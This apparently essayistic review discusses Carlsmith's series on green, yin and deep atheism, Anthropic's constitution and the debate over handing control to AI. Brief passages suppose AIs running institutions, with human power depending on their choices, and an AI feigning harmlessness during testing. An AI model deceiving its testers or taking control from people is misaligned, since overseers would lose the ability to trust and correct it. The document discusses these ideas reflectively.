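In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. In the current phase of AI development, that means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken views or flawed values. On a single yin-yang scale, Anthropic looks yang and Claude looks yin, since the company decides what the model should value and the model is supposed to leave human checks in place.

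Mutual dependence describes the relationship between Anthropic and Claude better than a scale from control to letting go. Claude's constitution keeps some firm rules but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Explanations help only if the model can apply them in situations its makers did not foresee, so Anthropic gives up some detailed control and relies on Claude's judgement. Oversight also works better when the model doesn't resist it, and if people are ever to relax it safely, they will need evidence about Claude's behaviour that Claude helps them gather. The dependence is still very unequal, because Anthropic wrote the constitution and can retrain the model.

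The dispute in November was about whether people should hand control to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. Supporters of this view cite the example of self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society.

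Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amanda Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control while changing little in what they build. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

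A passenger in a self-driving car is receptive to the machine's steering, but the car must follow the passenger's choice of destination. Amodei's distinction would preserve a similar division for society, with AI doing more of the work and democratic institutions setting the direction. His point concerns who sets the goals. A single scale would miss this, because it would show only that he wants somewhat less letting go than the employees Mills described. The arrangement could still fail if people kept the right to choose but no longer understood the choices. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that finance, politics and science will all become too complicated for humans to follow.

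Some people expect a handover without welcoming it. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay by Dean Ball adapted from a lecture at Harvard, examines how people can keep control of their institutions. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI but was giving his own views. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

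Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He told her that he did not prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but saw no alternative to it after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. He most feared that everyone might die. Carlsmith links yin with trust, but this man has little trust. He is resigned to the outcome while working to bring it about, and that combination has no obvious place on a scale from control to letting go.

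Mutual dependence might not survive a handover of power to AIs. Today people depend on the police and the courts, which depend on people to staff them. In the interview with Patel, Carlsmith described a world in which AIs run both and humans struggle to understand what is happening. Once AIs are vastly more powerful than people, he said, whether people keep any power depends on what the AIs choose to do. Such AIs might need nothing from humans in return. Carlsmith thought a voluntary handover somewhat safer than a sudden leap in AI power inside a single project, but he wanted people to have "a really developed understanding" of the likely results before attempting a handover.

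## How did readers on LessWrong and elsewhere respond?

Carlsmith posted the series on LessWrong, where many of its first readers held the views he was criticising. Users still ranked his work highly in the forum's annual vote on which posts, at least a year after publication, have held up best. They nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and 363 people voted. Carlsmith took first place and six of the top fifty. His other posts about AI that year were also eligible, so the result doesn't measure the series alone. But the series clearly did well, because one reviewer who thought it overrated was puzzled that *On green* and the rest had ranked so high. The forum's moderators also picked at least three of the ten essays as recommended reading.

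Some readers valued the essays but rejected much of what Carlsmith argued. The clearest example is John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose review of *On green* started the main dispute.

### Is green only a feeling?

Wentworth wrote that he thinks of few LessWrong essays as often as *On green*, mostly because it helps him recognise something he dislikes. When he first read it, he thought Carlsmith had described green very well, but he wanted nothing to do with green himself. He considers deep atheism "just straightforwardly correct" and thinks green is the mistake of believing the world is warm and caring because one has warm feelings toward it.

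After rereading the essay, Wentworth suggested that those feelings come from oxytocin, a hormone associated with companionate love, the affection people have for family and close friends. Some people say they feel the same thing toward all of humanity, and a few extend it to animals, trees or the whole universe. Wentworth guessed that this was roughly what Carlsmith meant by green. He also thinks he probably can't feel the effects of oxytocin, for genetic reasons, which would explain why green doesn't move him.

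Wentworth then considered the objection that people with normal oxytocin may trust the world about as much as they should, while he trusts it too little. He rejected this because human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful, and it would be strange if a single hormone corrected an error in that reasoning. He thought it more likely that babies and families are not very useful to the people who look after them, so evolution made people love them for their own sake, and that love sometimes extended to trees. On this account, green is something that some people value. Wentworth doesn't object to that, but he doubts that people who lack the feeling need more green to get what they want.

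Two readers offered their own experience as evidence against the hormone theory. One, who disliked green as much as Wentworth did, feels companionate love so strongly that as a small child they grew attached to old shoes and felt guilty about eating frozen peas because the peas might have become plants. The other, who feels about an average amount of love, also disliked green and thought it had more to do with treating life as a story. Two anecdotes can't settle the question, but Wentworth's theory also began with one person's account of himself.

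Whether green is useful doesn't depend on the hormone. One reader replied to Wentworth that green helps people because they have limited understanding and live among other minds. Those who appreciate green, the reader argued, are more likely to leave an old arrangement alone until they know what it is for, less likely to cause a disaster by acting on their own judgement when others have held back, and easier for other people to trust. The reader admitted that a single agent in an otherwise mindless universe would gain much less from it.

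Another reader objected that this was not green at all. They wouldn't casually cut down a rare tree either, but only because it might turn out to matter later, like a quest item in a video game. The first reader answered that people should sometimes adopt a green outlook even when they can't see its use, because it will fairly often prove useful in ways they could not have foreseen.

Another reader recalled learning to swim as an anxious child, struggling to stay up and getting a nose full of water when they needed to relax and let the water carry them. Years later they gave up on a difficult textbook, slept, and found the next day that it made sense. Both are good examples of yielding as a skill, which Carlsmith's definition of yin tends to leave out. But relaxing in water works because human bodies float, as the father teaching the child presumably knew, whereas Timothy Treadwell relaxed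 among bears and was killed by one.

The same reader cited China's campaign to exterminate sparrows as an example of what happens when planners are not green enough. Wentworth could reply that the planners needed to know more about sparrows. One commenter argued similarly that such failures show a lack of skill, and that people often try a hopeless method, fail, and then declare the problem beyond human understanding. Another answered that some systems may always be beyond us, because if people became superintelligent, their politics and relationships would grow more complicated too, and they might understand each other no better than they do now.

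That exchange comes closest to the question Carlsmith raised in *On green*, whether people with far more knowledge and power would still have any use for yin. Nobody in the discussion had strong evidence either way. People have good reason to be humble about forests and economies today, but that reason weakens as they come to understand them.

Carlsmith, however, thinks attunement helps people discover what matters to them, so his case does not rest on its usefulness. Wentworth takes what people want as given. Another reader defended Carlsmith's view by comparing values with beliefs. Through a lifetime of contact with the world, a person learns both that they are sitting at a desk and that one short story is excellent and another mediocre. The second judgement may contain as much information about the world as the first. If so, someone who dismisses green as other people's taste could be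 missing something they would have come to value. Wentworth's argument doesn't rule this out, though the comparison doesn't show that he is missing anything.

### A luxury of the safe

One reader defined green as the idea that you don't have to strive for anything. Another objected that only someone who wasn't starving, freezing or running from a tiger could say that. On this view, modern civilisation has protected people from nature so well that they idealise it, and any living thing puts its own survival first.

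One of several people who answered said that rest and openness are much older than modern comfort, citing prehistoric humans telling ghost stories around a fire and cats lying in the sun. This reader added that an animal in danger also needs other qualities, because no colour can keep anyone alive by itself. Another thought that people need very little material security before they can be receptive. The objector agreed that yin was ancient but doubted that it mattered much to people before farming made life more stable.

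The objection works well against green defined as a refusal to strive, but that definition came from a commenter. Carlsmith also counts openness to evidence as yin, and someone chased by a tiger needs to see where the tiger is. The Serenity Prayer, which he cites, is popular with recovering alcoholics, whose lives are often not comfortable.

Some readers took receptivity further than Carlsmith would. He imagines meeting an emissary from an alien civilisation, billions of years old and a veteran of interstellar wars, and says that he should obviously be scared. A reader who identified with green disagreed, saying they would feel blessed and grateful, and that if the alien decided to kill them, fear would do nothing to prevent it. The point about fear may be true of a visitor nobody could resist, but it is a poor guide to AI systems that people are still building and could decide not to build.

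### Can anyone distrust the universe?

Another objection was that deep atheism is not atheistic enough. One commenter wrote that trust and distrust are social emotions, so a person who distrusts nature is still treating it as someone. The commenter wanted atheists to stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, then to governments, corporations and AI, and even to the processes that make up our own minds.

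Carlsmith's definition of trust as counting on something to end up good partly answers this, since people can distrust thin ice without supposing that it dislikes them. But he also writes about Nature as a dead-eyed mother who eats her babies, which invites the complaint. The commenter's remedy seems riskier for AI than for the weather, because an AI system that plans and models its testers might pretend to be harmless during a test, whether or not it has anything we would call a desire.

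### Plumwood and the one who accepts

In *Tasteless* (2008), published after her death, the environmental philosopher Val Plumwood reflects on being seized by a crocodile and on burying her son in a country cemetery full of plants. She rejects both the idea that a soul lives on in a spirit realm and the idea that death simply ends a person's story, because both leave out that humans are food. She prefers to think of life as circulating, so that a death can give life to others in the ecological community.

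A LessWrong commenter recommended the paper to anyone who wanted green explained from the inside. The commenter suggested that Plumwood would call the rationalists the real theists, because they have given up God but still imagine a judge who stands apart from the world and evaluates it. Even "yin", in the sense of accepting nature, would then be a mistake, because it assumes that one party accepts and another is accepted.

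This resembles the complaint that Carlsmith neglects the mutual dependence of yin and yang. Both critics deny that a person can stand outside the world and choose how much of it to let in, but they disagree about what should replace that picture. Yin and yang depend on each other because they differ. The commenter wants to remove the difference between the person and nature altogether, which would leave nothing to depend on anything else. Plumwood's own argument seems closer to the Chinese idea than the comment does, because people can nourish others when they die only if there are others to nourish.

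Carlsmith had partly anticipated the point. In *On green*, he sides with the philosopher Martin Buber, who thought that spirit arises between a person and what that person is not. Carlsmith hopes "not to merge, but to stand face to face", and thinks that in love, complete merging would lose the joy of meeting someone else. He also accepts that he is part of nature himself. These views are consistent, since a dancer and a partner are both parts of nature and still two people. But anyone who practices "accepting nature" needs to specify which part of nature is accepting which.

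### The Chinese terms

In the LessWrong discussions of *Deep atheism and AI risk*, *On green* and the closing essay, readers argued far more about nature and trust than about Chinese thought. Apart from the native speaker who found Carlsmith's colouring of yang discordant, one reader of *On green* said that his use of yin and yang was confusing. This reader had tried Wikipedia's article, which Carlsmith had also consulted, but it hadn't helped. They later added that *Deep atheism and AI risk* had the explanation they wanted.

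In a third comment, a reader objected to Buber's view of Buddhism as a doctrine of dissolving into the world, saying that many forms of Buddhism do not require this as a goal. Carlsmith had attributed this view to Buber but didn't question it.

Another commenter challenged the closing essay with an example from Chinese history, in which rulers had some success in getting subjects to feel toward the sovereign what they felt toward a parent or a god. The commenter granted that Carlsmith's purpose was much kinder, but thought the example showed feelings can go wrong when people move them out of the setting they developed in. That is a reason for caution about directing mother love or loyalty at the universe. The commenter also asked whether Carlsmith was describing his own psychology or recommending it to everyone, and whether his confidence in liberal tolerance came from experience with humans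 that might not carry over to AGI.

### Length

The reviewer who was puzzled by the ranking had found *On green* frustrating, then reread the whole series to check whether that was unfair and decided it was not. They called the writing exquisite, but thought Carlsmith had ended up about where he began, close to Yudkowsky, after roughly a book's length of writing. They thought a few paragraphs would have been enough for the useful points, such as that people should not fix the future's values too early or throw away what they don't understand, and that technical alignment work was more urgent. Another reader asked for a follow-up with "a more diagrammy, mathsy approach" and more clearly defined concepts.

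One moderator also found *Deep atheism and AI risk* more long-winded than they would like, but wrote that it worked as a guided meditation on a subject that it might be wrong to rush. They said the closing essay offered no simple takeaway because its purpose was slow reflection.

Carlsmith posted brief summaries while the series was coming out, and he reduced it to a single chart for his Stanford lecture. The argument about control is still convincing when condensed this way, but his account of attunement probably would not be. It depends on examples like Zadie Smith's sudden love of Joni Mitchell, and a reader who gets only the conclusion has little reason to believe it.

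### A name for something missing

The warmest readers often praised Carlsmith for giving them words for ideas. One said *On green* had revealed a blind spot in much thinking about AI risk, not just Yudkowsky's. This reader said that they and others tended to shut out some deep intuitions about superintelligence because these were hard to turn into forceful arguments. The reader still couldn't say what the intuitions were, but could now tell people that something green was missing. Another reader, returning to *Deep atheism and AI risk* after two years, had forgotten nearly all the details but remembered the name. Wentworth was also glad to have a name, though for something he wants to avoid.

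This is weaker than agreement, since a person can have a name for something that doesn't exist. In a more specific and useful comment, one reader described a simple AI agent that predicts the future with one component, scores the predictions with another, and carries out whichever plan scores best. The agent seeks knowledge and power because they raise the score, but green is "absent altogether". Anyone who reasons about AI with that model will leave green out without having decided to. That may be right when predicting how such an agent would behave, but it would be a mistake to assume that people are built the same way.

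One reader, who summarised Carlsmith's whole series, argued that if people cannot trust anything they do not control, they have to picture an AI as either a tool or a competitor. The reader thought Carlsmith was trying to describe another kind of relationship, for which we lack good concepts, and noted that an AI in that relationship with us could still ruin the future.

### Responses elsewhere

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader posted an unfinished essay comparing the series with Clive Barker's novel *Imajica* and the video game *Destiny*. The reader illustrated yin with the novel's Goddesses, whom a commanding God has persecuted. They are "pliant with a core of steel" and change the world as a stream erodes a mountain. This image closely resembles the water of the *Daodejing*, though the essay doesn't mention Chinese texts.

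The writer also took the series to recommend balance, but added a qualification from *Destiny*: "A sea half of water and half of poison is not in balance." A footnote gives an example from biology that also appears in the game. The protein p53 can force a cell to destroy itself if it begins to grow out of control. This is harsh on the cell, but without it the body would be much more vulnerable to cancer. So the writer blamed moral atrocities on the worship of yang, not on yang itself, which also brings medicine and the rule of law.

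Outside the forums, Patel recommended the series as "excellent" when he released his interview with Carlsmith in August 2024. Robin Hanson, one of the main people Carlsmith was answering, does not seem to have replied publicly. Carlsmith thought parts of Hanson's critique were implausible but said it pointed at "a real discomfort". They disagree about facts as well as attitude. Hanson expects AIs to resemble humans fairly closely because they will have to fit into human roles and obey human laws.

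Nielsen gave the most developed response. He was surprised by how often deep atheism came up in his thinking about other subjects. He considers the name awkward, because someone could believe in God and still find the universe hostile, or think God cruel. His example is C. S. Lewis, who wondered after his wife's death whether people were rats in a laboratory. Nielsen says such grief changes a person's basic stance even though they have learned no new statistics about illness. He also doubts that anyone can yet turn deep atheism into a clear scientific question, since friendliness evolved in mammals and a few other animals and is of no use to an amoeba.

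Nielsen calls his position "optimistic cosmism". He agrees that the universe seems indifferent, but finds it remarkable that small physical systems such as humans can understand their surroundings and make part of them safe, with immune systems, courts and cities. We can easily imagine universes where nothing could do this. Deep atheists could accept these facts, and Carlsmith praises what people have built. But Yudkowsky stresses that nobody is looking after us, while Nielsen is struck by how much we can do for ourselves in this universe.

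Nielsen is not sure that a safe place built by people will last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations may eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If so, the properties that allow people to build a safe place would also allow them to ruin it. Nielsen writes that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his habitual optimism.
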